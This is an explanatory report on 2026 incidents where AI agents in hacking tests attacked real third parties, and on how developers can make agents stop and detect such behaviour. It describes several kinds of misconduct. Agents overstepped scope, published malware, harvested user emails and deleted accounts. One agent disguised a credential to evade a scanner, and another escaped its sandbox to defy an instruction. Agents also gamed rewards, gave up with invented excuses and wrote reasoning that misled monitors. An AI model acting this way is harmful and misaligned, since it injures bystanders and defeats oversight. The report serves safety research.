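Anthropic's replays varied whether the target was real and whether the agent had permission, but not whether the attack would earn a score. A better test would vary the score separately. Researchers could tell an agent that a system is real, that nobody has authorised access, and that the scorer will accept the flag however the agent obtains it. An obedient agent should stop, while a reward-seeking one should continue. If researchers then said that the scorer would reject any flag from that system, the reward-seeking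 agent should stop too.

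## How can an agent be designed to stop by itself?

An agent that is unsure whether its target is off limits can weigh the value of continuing, *V*, against the possible harm, *H*. Under the threshold rule, it should stop once the probability that it would be attacking a real system without permission reaches *V*/(*V* + *H*). If *V* is 1 and *H* is 99, that threshold is 1%.

By that standard, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 should have stopped, given their own estimates of 25% and 5%. A developer could instruct or train an agent to apply the rule, but the result would depend on numbers that the agent is badly placed to estimate.

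### Who supplies the numbers

The harm falls on a third party, whom nobody consults. If the agent sets *H* itself and puts it ten times too low, at 9.9, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, and an agent that estimates *p* at 5% goes ahead. A developer could prevent this by fixing *H* in advance for each type of action. If reading a public page has an *H* of 1, the agent may go on until *p* reaches 50%. If deleting an account has an *H* of 999, it must stop at 0.1%. Fixed values are crude, because a single value for deletions would cover both a forgotten trial account and the only copy of a medical record, but the agent can't adjust them to suit its task.

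*V* is easy to overstate because the flag may be worth 1, but a single step towards it is worth only what it adds to the chance of getting the flag. Suppose an agent finds 100 neighbouring machines, one of which holds the flag, and each has an independent 0.9% chance of belonging to a bystander. If the agent sets *V* to 1 for every machine, each one passes the 1% test. But if it tries all 100, it has about a 60% chance of breaking into at least one bystander's machine (1 − 0.991^100). The correct value for each attempt is about 0.01, which lowers the threshold to about 0.01%.

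An agent can also underestimate *H* by considering only its next step. When a researcher challenged Mythos 5 over its 5% estimate, the model replied that it was only registering a throwaway account, which was not itself the harmful act, and that it would abort if it met identity checks that looked genuine. The researcher was questioning a paused copy of the transcript, so the model in the original run had made no such promise. When it needed a phone number to register, it looked for ways to get one. Registering an account does little harm, but this account was for publishing a malicious package. The agent should apply the threshold when it commits to a plan, using the harm the whole plan would do.

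The estimate of *p* is the weakest part of the rule, because an agent can keep going by lowering it. A developer could instead take the estimate from a second model that reviews actions, or from a fresh copy of the agent, since fresh copies of Mythos 5 judge the same evidence far more accurately. Training an agent to state *p* and then rewarding it for finishing would make this problem worse, because the agent would get more reward by reporting 0.9% than by reporting 5%.

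The agent can also check before deciding. At *p* = 5%, going on has an expected value of −4 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99), and stopping has a value of 0. Checking who owns the target first, and going on only if it is part of the exercise, has an expected value of 0.94 if the check is reliable and reduces the value by 0.01. Most agents in these cases did not check, and checking helps only if the agent interprets the result fairly. Anthropic's test model did check, but it reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. Even if such an unreliable check never mistook a simulation for a real system, a result of "simulated" should lower an estimate of 5% only to about 3.8%, still well above the threshold.

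### Treating unlisted systems as real

A simpler rule is for the agent to treat every system as real and off limits unless its instructions list that system as in scope, which requires no estimate of *p*. Under this rule, Opus 4.7 would have left the real company alone whether or not the organisers had an arrangement with it, and arguing that the internet was simulated would not have changed what Mythos 5 was allowed to do.

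The flat rule gives up some useful work. Suppose agents come across 1,000 unlisted systems, of which 50 belong to bystanders and 950 are harmless parts of the exercise. With *V* = 1 and *H* = 99, agents that always go on produce a net loss of 4,000 (950 − 50 × 99), agents that follow the flat rule produce 0, and agents that judge every case perfectly produce a gain of 950. To do better than the flat rule, agents that use their own judgement would have to recognise at least 41 of the 50 bystanders' systems (82%), even if they never stopped by mistake. The test model backed off in 5.5% of replays after seeing a real company's name.

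These figures support using the flat rule in hacking exercises, where the organisers know every machine they have set up. It is harder to list in advance what an agent will need for ordinary work. A coding agent may need to read documentation on dozens of sites that nobody anticipated, and blocking them all would make it useless. A developer could let the agent read any public page but allow it to log in, change anything or publish anything only on listed systems. This would have stopped the worst of what Opus 4.7 did while still letting it view the company's home page.

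The list will sometimes be wrong, so agents need a way to ask for an addition. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission in AISI's simulations, and the harness replied with a stock message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. If nobody is available to answer, a safer stock message would tell the agent to leave unlisted systems alone and carry on with the rest of the task.

An agent still has to interpret the words of a flat rule. In tests designed to provoke biased reasoning, Anthropic found a model arguing that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A list of permitted systems leaves less room for this kind of argument than a list of forbidden attacks, because the agent would have to argue that the public registry was on the permitted list.

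### Scope as an instruction

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the scope in the prompt, including the targets, permitted actions and limits of the network. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access".

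If someone has configured the environment wrongly, it matters whether the prompt says that there is no internet or instructs the agent not to use it. An agent that has been told there is no internet and then reaches a website may conclude that the website is fake. Anthropic thinks its own false claim of this kind may have led its models to question whether the systems they saw were real. An instruction not to use the internet still applies when the connection turns out to be open, so an agent that reaches a website can tell that it has broken the instruction.

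AISI's July test had no such instruction, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.

Where the scope statement appears also matters, because the effect of a reminder on Mythos 5 faded within a few turns. A harness could repeat the scope just before any action that reaches a new system. Anthropic's replays covered only a few turns, though, and they don't show whether a reminder would still work after an agent had read it hundreds of times.

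Warnings about harm also seem to work best before an attack starts. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes replays of the run in which Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project. When researchers edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, the share of replays in which it started the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. (Kumari gives 13% as the highest rate among three other models, so one of the two articles may have mixed up its figures.)

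According to Infobae, the model became convinced by its own progress notes that its approach had already proved sound, which made it resistant to later signs of harm. Anthropic calls this momentum. If a summary records only the plan and the progress, the agent keeps its momentum but loses its earlier doubts. Developers could change the harness to copy the original scope statement word for word into every summary, along with any doubt the agent has raised about who owns a system.

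Scope statements still fail with some models, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that identifies an action as out of scope and takes it anyway needs different training or an outside barrier.

### A way out of the task

An agent can hold back from one system more easily if it has something else to do, but on an impossible task it may have nothing else. It then needs a way to end the run and say why. In replays, Anthropic offered its test model a command for doing this, which carried no penalty but required a valid reason.

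Removing the penalty for stopping takes away the incentive to keep trying regardless of the consequences. Requiring a reason discourages the agent from quitting whenever a task gets difficult, which models do tend to do. When Anthropic sorted the episodes of mild biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, it labelled 18.6% of them as manufactured excuses to give up. In the example it published, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. So the same habit of reasoning towards a convenient conclusion can make an agent quit one task too early and refuse to quit another.

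Developers should also test the exit command before a run begins, to avoid repeating what happened to the early Opus 4.6. The test takes little effort, because they only have to start the environment, issue the command and see whether the run ends.

Preventing impossible tasks is better than relying on agents to report them. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle before they run it. That check would have caught some of the ExploitGym tasks but not the test model's exercise, which became impossible only partway through. Long runs therefore also need a check that the target is still there, and the harness should end the run if it isn't.

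### Rewarding agents for stopping

Whether an agent uses an exit offered in its instructions depends partly on what training has rewarded. Suppose that training gives 1 point for an honest solution and nothing for a report that the task is impossible. An agent that cares only about points has no reason to file such a report, however sure it is. If a correct report also earns 1 point and a false one earns nothing, the best choice depends on *q*, the agent's estimate of the chance that the task is impossible. An agent that solves half of the solvable tasks it keeps working on should report once *q* is above one third, because at that point the expected points from reporting, *q*, equal those from continuing, (1 − *q*) × 0.5. If false reports also earned 1 point, the agent should report at once without doing any work.

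The middle scheme works only if the grader can identify which tasks are impossible. Anthropic ensures this by deliberately adding a legitimate obstacle to an existing training task that blocks its solution. It then rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The developer can also train on the original task, so that the model has to determine which version it has been given.

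Anthropic left its early exercises of this kind out of the released Mythos 5 because it was unsure of their quality, had little evidence that they helped, and saw weak signs that they made the model lazier. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic no longer thinks the exercises were particularly responsible for laziness.

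The version with more of these exercises later did better on biased reasoning. But both versions had improved since their training split, so ordinary training accounts for some of the gain. The exercises may not explain all of the remaining difference either, because Anthropic had also changed the released model's rewards to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions. An agent that has learned to ask fewer questions may also be less likely to ask whether a system is in scope.

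Agents can also learn to game rewards for good behaviour. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, partly because the model had learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. A reward for stopping could fail similarly, producing agents that convincingly report that a task is impossible without having checked.

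OpenAI also plans to train models to avoid harming third parties. In pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from a very large body of text, OpenAI says it is adding material on destructive actions and unauthorised access. During reinforcement learning, it plans to use more models that score an agent's conduct and discourage unsafe actions, and to cover more situations in which an agent could harm outsiders. It also wants to make agents harder to influence through unverified channels, such as the message board.

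These are sensible responses to what happened, but OpenAI's report gives no results for them. The Hugging Face transcripts suggest that more knowledge about harm may not be enough, since many agents already recognised that they were acting outside their task. Training has to change what those agents do after they recognise a boundary, so it must include tasks that they can't solve without crossing one.

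### Removing broken training tasks

Adding good exercises does little if the rest of the training rewards the opposite behavior. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to its main set for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and put them back only after they were fixed.

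Training in exploitable environments can lead a model to behave harmfully, as it did with the Opus 4.8 variant that attacked a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic had trained the variant on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier training or that reviewers had found exploitable. It also tampered with its own reward and, in one test, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons.

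The experiment is weaker evidence that removing such environments stops the behaviour. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, after the freeze, and it was the worst of the company's models in these incidents, though part of its training may have predated the repairs. The cleaning was also incomplete, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

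Some faults are also hard to define. OpenAI points out that users may want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts. Copying an answer from a public website may be cheating in one task and good research in another. A developer who removed every task with an unexpected solution would lose much of what makes agents useful, so the more practical test is whether the shortcut relied on access nobody had granted.

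### Testing with no permitted solution

Anthropic's pre-release tests for models now include its simulated hacking exercise, which has no permitted solution. An auditor model builds the scenario and simulates the surrounding systems. Anthropic counts a run as severely harmful if the agent fakes an identity, plants something malicious, deceives a person or breaks into a third party's system.

Mythos 5's rate of 82% was far above the rest. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%, and Opus 4.8's was 39%. If each model had 150 runs, chance could plausibly explain the nine-point gap between Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.7, but not the gap between either of them and Mythos 5.

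An agent that behaves well on one kind of impossible task may behave badly on another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross a sandbox boundary in Anthropic's impossible engineering tasks, yet it did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 5 did less harm than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking runs but tried to cross the boundary in 26% of the engineering tasks. Developers who train an agent to stop in one setting therefore need to test it in others.

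The runs also show how agents justify exceeding their stated scope. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described those it dealt with as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude this. The second improvement matters more for safety, because an agent that stays in scope even when it thinks it is in a simulation doesn't have to judge correctly whether its environment is real.

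The test's main weakness is still the simulation, partly because the auditor's messages sometimes read as if a model wrote them. The test is therefore better for comparing models and catching a bad one before release than for predicting how often a released model will do harm.

### OpenAI's production instructions

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested production instructions that encourage the agent to stay within bounds and to prevent harmful actions. The hundredfold reduction in compromised infrastructure is a much larger effect than most training changes have shown, and developers can get it without retraining the model. But the result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own testing on a single benchmark, and the wording "can drop" describes a possible reduction, not an average one. OpenAI's report also attributes the harness and instructions to Codex in one passage and to ChatGPT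 in another, so it is slightly unclear which set-up was tested.

The figure is also relative. If 20% of agents compromised infrastructure with the simple instructions, fewer than 0.2% would with the production instructions. Among 20,000 agents, that could still be nearly 40. A low rate per agent is less reassuring when the agents can communicate. In July, a single agent found exposed credentials, and hundreds of others got them as a result.

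The result also doesn't show why the rate fell. The agents may have understood their limits better. They may also have refused to hack at all or given up sooner, either of which would reduce legitimate solutions as well as break-ins. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to report how many solvable tasks the agents completed under each set-up. It could also add the production instructions to the research harness, and vice versa, to find out whether the instructions or the harness lowered the rate.

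Whatever the explanation, the finding gives developers a reason to use production instructions in internal tests unless a test requires different ones. A test of maximum hacking ability may, because instructions that make an agent cautious could also hide what it can do.

### Penalties for impact

The measures so far depend on someone naming the systems or harms that matter. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising an agent for any large effect on its surroundings that isn't necessary for its task. This impact penalty is an attempt to calculate *H* in the threshold without a list of those systems or harms.

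*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures an agent's impact by how much harder it makes states of the world to reach. The method compares the agent's current situation with a baseline, such as the situation if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss, across all possible states, in how easily the agent can reach each state from its current situation compared with the baseline. If the retailer's agent deletes a customer record that has no backup, every state in which the record exists becomes unreachable, and the penalty is large. If the agent moves the record to another folder, it can move the record back, so the penalty is small.

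Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look instead at how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be how well the agent could achieve goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

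*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*N*) × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *R* is the reward for the task, *λ* sets how cautious the agent is, and *N* is a scaling factor, for example the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Suppose the retailer's agent has three auxiliary goals, with values of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing, so that *N* is 20. Changing a customer's password would change the values to 2, 6 and 9. The differences are 8, 0 and 5, which add up to 13. With *λ* = 2, the penalty is 1.3. If proving the weakness this way earns 1 point, the agent's total is −0.3, so it is better off doing nothing. Describing the weakness in its report earns 0.8 points but changes one value, from 4 to 3. The penalty is 0.1 and the total is 0.7, so the agent writes the report.

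Five of the 13 units in that example come from a goal that became easier. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages an agent from collecting passwords or taking control of servers even when the agent breaks nothing. Relative reachability counts only losses. An agent that copied the email addresses of 433 users would leave every state as reachable as before, so the measure would not penalise the privacy breach.

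Both methods need a baseline, and each choice of baseline creates a different bad incentive. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it may try to stop customers from placing orders. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it may undo its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The agent then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.

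Turner and colleagues' formula avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But an agent that has published a malicious package and then realises its mistake receives no further penalty for doing nothing while the package keeps spreading. It may be penalised for taking the package down, because that may change what it can achieve. An agent that has injured a third party should usually report what it did and may need to help reverse it, so this is a serious defect in such cases.

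The evidence for both methods comes mostly from small grid worlds, where a program can work out the consequences of every move. Turner and colleagues later got good results in a larger game world using a single random auxiliary goal. The methods are much harder to apply to a language-model agent on a network, because nobody can list the states of the internet and the agent has no table of values for auxiliary goals. A developer could ask a model to estimate those values, but the penalty would be only as accurate as the model's understanding of its surroundings. Mythos 5 believed, or at least wrote, that the public package registry was part of a simulation. A penalty based on that assumption would have counted little harm to anyone outside the simulation.

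An impact penalty can also block ordinary tasks, because many of them are supposed to have large effects. For example, a company may ask an agent to move its database to a new provider, which is hard to reverse. If *λ* is high enough to prevent an unauthorised deletion, it may also prevent the move. The agent needs to know which effects its users have authorised, and an impact penalty cannot supply that information.

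## How can developers see it happening?

When an agent does not stop by itself, its developer has to notice what it is doing. In 2026 that took from about a week to seven months. Anthropic did not discover attacks that its models had been making since April until it searched for them in late July, and it did not find the January attack until August. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had blocked the last of them.

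An agent leaves evidence in network traffic, on the machines it uses, in the commands it issues and in the reasoning it writes. These sources differ in how early they reveal harm and how often harmless runs leave the same evidence.

### Network traffic, host sensors and decoys

A network log records which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged, regardless of what the agent writes about its situation. If a sandbox should have no internet access, a single connection to an outside address shows that something is wrong. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published its malicious package around its 1,400th, so an alarm at the first outside connection would have given developers plenty of time to step in. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly.

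This alarm stops being useful once agents have a legitimate reason to connect. AISI had turned on internet access for its July test, so an outside connection proved nothing. Most web traffic is also encrypted, so a log of a visit to GitHub usually won't show whether the agent downloaded a tool or submitted malicious code. OpenAI's agents were even harder to spot because they reached the internet through the internal package store, which they were allowed to use. Developers therefore have to monitor the connections made by shared services as well as those made by agents. OpenAI says it is adding checks for intrusions, for data leaving its network and for unusual volumes of traffic on the connections it still allows.

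A host sensor is a program that records events on a machine, such as new user accounts and attempts to gain extra privileges. It can reveal a break-in that stays inside the developer's own network, but not whether the exercise called for one. Other security alarms have the same ambiguity, which makes signs of hacking easy to dismiss during a hacking test. On 27 June, OpenAI's security monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

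OpenAI's account lists two more alarms, one on 5 July after the package store failed and one on 19 July over unusual requests involving identities and permissions. It lists none from 7 to 13 July, when the agents rebuilt their board and attacked Hugging Face. An agent that controls a machine may also be able to interfere with the sensors on it. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Sensor records are safer if they go straight to a system that no agent can reach.

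OpenAI is also adding what it calls deception-based tripwires, though it does not describe them. A common form is the decoy credential, a password or key that looks genuine but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm. False alarms are rare, but a decoy catches only agents that find and try it. Even a decoy that catches few runs can expose a widespread problem, because one alarm is enough to make someone examine the other runs. If each of six harmful runs had an independent 30% chance of using a decoy, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 88% (1 − 0.7^6).

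In hacking tests, decoys have to be placed out of scope. Agents in a capture-the-flag exercise are right to use passwords they find on the target, so a decoy there would trigger alarms for correct behaviour. An agent that recognises a decoy also has reason to think its surroundings are staged, and Mythos 5 used that belief to justify its attack.

### Reviewing one action at a time

An action reviewer checks a command before the harness runs it. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a classifier checks each proposed action against a set of rules, unless the user has already approved that kind of action. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

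Anthropic does not use auto mode in hacking tests because it would block too much, but the company ran auto mode over the transcripts of the first three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the test model's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The test model rarely continued an attack after a block, but auto mode would have blocked few of its actions.

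Anthropic suspects that the test model's transcript looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to obstruct. The most important information missing from the classifier's input was the list of machines the exercise covered. With that list, it could have detected that the neighbouring machines were out of scope. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

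The stricter filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products would have protected the third parties, but they would also have prevented the test. They would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet.

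OpenAI's equivalent, called auto-review, has another model check tool calls that require elevated permissions and either block risky ones or ask the user to confirm them. But an agent can do harm with permissions it already has. The agents that built OpenAI's first message board in May posted their notes using credentials OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, so a reviewer of this kind might never have checked those posts.

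### Harmful sequences of harmless steps

Reviewing actions one at a time also misses harm that comes from how they combine. Looking up one customer's record to investigate a bug is routine, but 50,000 such look-ups amount to copying the customer database. The purpose of a step matters too, as with the email and registry accounts that Mythos 5 opened to publish malware.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. While trying to solve a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. A reviewer that saw only this second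 attempt might have approved it, because the decisive evidence against it was the earlier block.

In another case, OpenAI told the same model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, which it uses for internal messaging. The public project that the model was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub. Submitting results to an open-source project is normally harmless, so a reviewer needed the user's original instruction to see the problem. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used its ideas.

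After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a run. OpenAI describes the question as "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session and alert the user.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. It gives no figures, and it warns that the model may not have misbehaved in the same way in the recreations. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process on the machine that the model had permission to end, but it timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated the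 command as low severity because it timed out, the rating understates the harm it could have done.

Reading whole sequences takes a lot of computation. A monitor that reread the full transcript after each of Mythos 5's 1,881 actions would process about 1.8 million actions in total (1,881 × 1,882 / 2). Checking every 50 actions would reduce that to about 35,000 but would delay detection. Opus 4.7 downloaded every user's email address within 45 actions of finding the real company, so a check every 50 actions might have come too late to protect the addresses. It would have come before the model deleted an account, about 95 actions after the discovery.

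A harmful sequence of actions can also be split across several agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found exposed credentials and posted them on a message board, and others used them. A monitor that followed each run separately would have seen one agent reading a public dataset and another logging in with credentials from the board. It could have connected the two only by reading the board or comparing runs.

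### Reading the agent's reasoning

A chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. More than 1,300 actions before it published anything, Mythos 5 considered whether publishing to the real registry would be a real attack. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several institutions, recommends monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods but warns that this approach may be fragile.

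Anthropic's incidents show that reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran part of its offline monitoring, which examines transcripts after the fact, on the three runs. The monitor uses Opus 4.8 to flag suspicious activity and then filters the results.

| Run | Result with reasoning included | Result with reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged |
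| Opus 4.7 | About 50% of the attack's actions flagged | Not reported |
| Test model | Run flagged | Nothing flagged |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Without the reasoning, the monitor judged only the actions, which showed an agent publishing malware, and flagged about half of them. In the test model's run, the reasoning helped the monitor. It flagged the run only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it, and the harm was hard to detect from the actions alone.

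A developer could therefore run a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either version flags the run. That would have caught all three of these runs. It would also cause more false alarms. If each version wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, the two together could flag up to 2%.

A monitor that searched the agent's reasoning for expressions of concern would also miss many attacks, as the experiments of Järviniemi and colleagues showed. A better monitor would compare the agent's actions with the scope it was given and check the agent's account of its surroundings.

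Neither reasoning text nor logs are fully reliable evidence. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

Developers can accidentally make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable while it behaves as before. Anthropic discovered that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on reasoning, and it changed its software to reduce the risk. Training a model against a monitor's alarms could similarly teach it to avoid the alarms instead of the behaviour that triggers them. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses during reinforcement learning to avoid encouraging this.

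Tools that examine a model's internal activity might eventually provide evidence missing from its reasoning, but their signals are still weak. When Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, Anthropic found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in the text, versus 8.2% in similar text. A gap that small may help researchers study a known incident, but it would be a poor basis for an alarm.

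### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it found six harmful runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose a monitor catches all six and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 1,416 alarms, of which 1,410 are false. At 15 minutes per alarm, a person would need about 354 hours to check them all.

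Let *b* be the share of runs that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are genuine is *rb*/(*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's 141,006 runs, assuming that the monitor catches all six harmful ones.

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
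|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |

Long runs make false alarms more likely for monitors that judge every action. A monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless actions would raise at least one alarm in about 85% of harmless runs with 1,881 actions, the length of Mythos 5's run (1 − 0.999^1,881). Anthropic's offline monitor flagged 1% of Mythos 5's actions, or about 19, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would produce about as many flags in a harmless run of the same length.

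Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore alarms, including correct ones like the warnings about training environments that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that raised alarms much less often. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined sessions after they had ended and passed suspicious ones to people. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. That is at most about one moderate alert in 10,000 sessions, which a small team can handle. The figures don't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed.

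### Searching the transcripts afterwards

A developer can reduce false alarms by having a second monitor check the runs that the first one flags. In the example above, if the second monitor kept all six harmful runs among the 1,416 flagged and 1% of the others, only 14 false alarms would remain. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If an agent's claim that its target is simulated misleads both, the second adds little.

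Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling can easily miss rare events. Anthropic does not say how large its samples were, but a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six harmful ones (1 − 0.99^6), and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

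The July review was much broader. Anthropic began it on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. But AI agents had chosen which transcripts to include, and they overlooked a set from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the January incident in that set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A more accurate monitor would not have caught the incident in July, because the review did not include those transcripts.

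Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The automated scan flagged about 1.9% of them, or 9.2 million, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found only the four known incidents.

The two stages checked for different things, which reduced the cost of review. The scan checked only whether a model could have reached an outside system, which software can do cheaply. If a careful review cost 10 cents per transcript, reviewing all 481 million would cost about $48 million, while reviewing the 9.2 million that the scan passed on would cost $920,000. But any harmful run that the scan missed would never have reached Claude. If the scan passes on 95% of harmful runs and Claude identifies 90% of those, the search finds about 86% of them overall.

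Harmful runs were so rare, at seven among 9.2 million, that a 1% false-positive rate in the second stage would still have produced about 92,000 false alarms. To keep false alarms below 100, Claude could wrongly flag no more than about one transcript in 92,000. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts Claude flagged or how many of the flagged transcripts were read by people.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check but a small one. With only four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such incidents it would find runs from 40% to 100%. All four also came from exercises built by the same firm, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The scan might have missed a different kind of harm, such as an agent misusing an internal service without contacting any outside address.

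Searching past runs comes too late to prevent any harm they caused, but it lets a developer notify the people affected and repair its training. OpenAI searched millions of past runs and learned that break-outs had been rewarded during its training.

### Monitors tested in hindsight

OpenAI says that if its current monitor of agents' reasoning had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding, and it has since extended that monitoring to training and evaluations. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

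A page sent more than a day before the breach could still have come after some of the harm. Agents first got private files from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, so OpenAI's claim allows for a page as late as about 04:40 UTC on 10 July. By then, agents had already broken into the Modal customer's sandbox, on the morning of 9 July, and used another company's exposed credentials that evening. An earlier page was possible, because the agents had created the new message board on the afternoon of 8 July, but OpenAI does not say when the page would have come.

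Tests like these overstate how well a monitor works because its makers already know what to look for. OpenAI writes that it made its retrospective reviews better at finding this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". Suppose a monitor's makers try ten versions on three known cases, and each version catches a harmful run half the time. Each version then has a 12.5% chance of catching all three. If the versions' results are independent, there is about a 74% chance that at least one gets a perfect score (1 − 0.875^10). The makers would naturally choose that one, even though it would still catch only half of new cases.

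A test on harmful runs alone also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every run would also have given more than a day's warning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 runs were harmless and its monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have had to find the real warning among about 200 false ones. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either its current monitor or auto-review.

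An agent in an old transcript also cannot respond to the monitor. In a live run, an agent that is blocked may stop, as Opus 4.7 usually did in Anthropic's replays, or try another way, as Mythos 5 often did. Developers can learn little about which would have happened from the share of recorded actions that a reviewer would have flagged.

Anthropic's tests share some of these weaknesses. After the July incidents, the company built live monitors to detect escapes from a sandbox, and it says they reliably catch the behaviour in those incidents. Developers should expect at least that from monitors built for the purpose. Anthropic's tests of its older monitors are more informative, because it had not designed those monitors around these cases and it published the failures as well as the successes.

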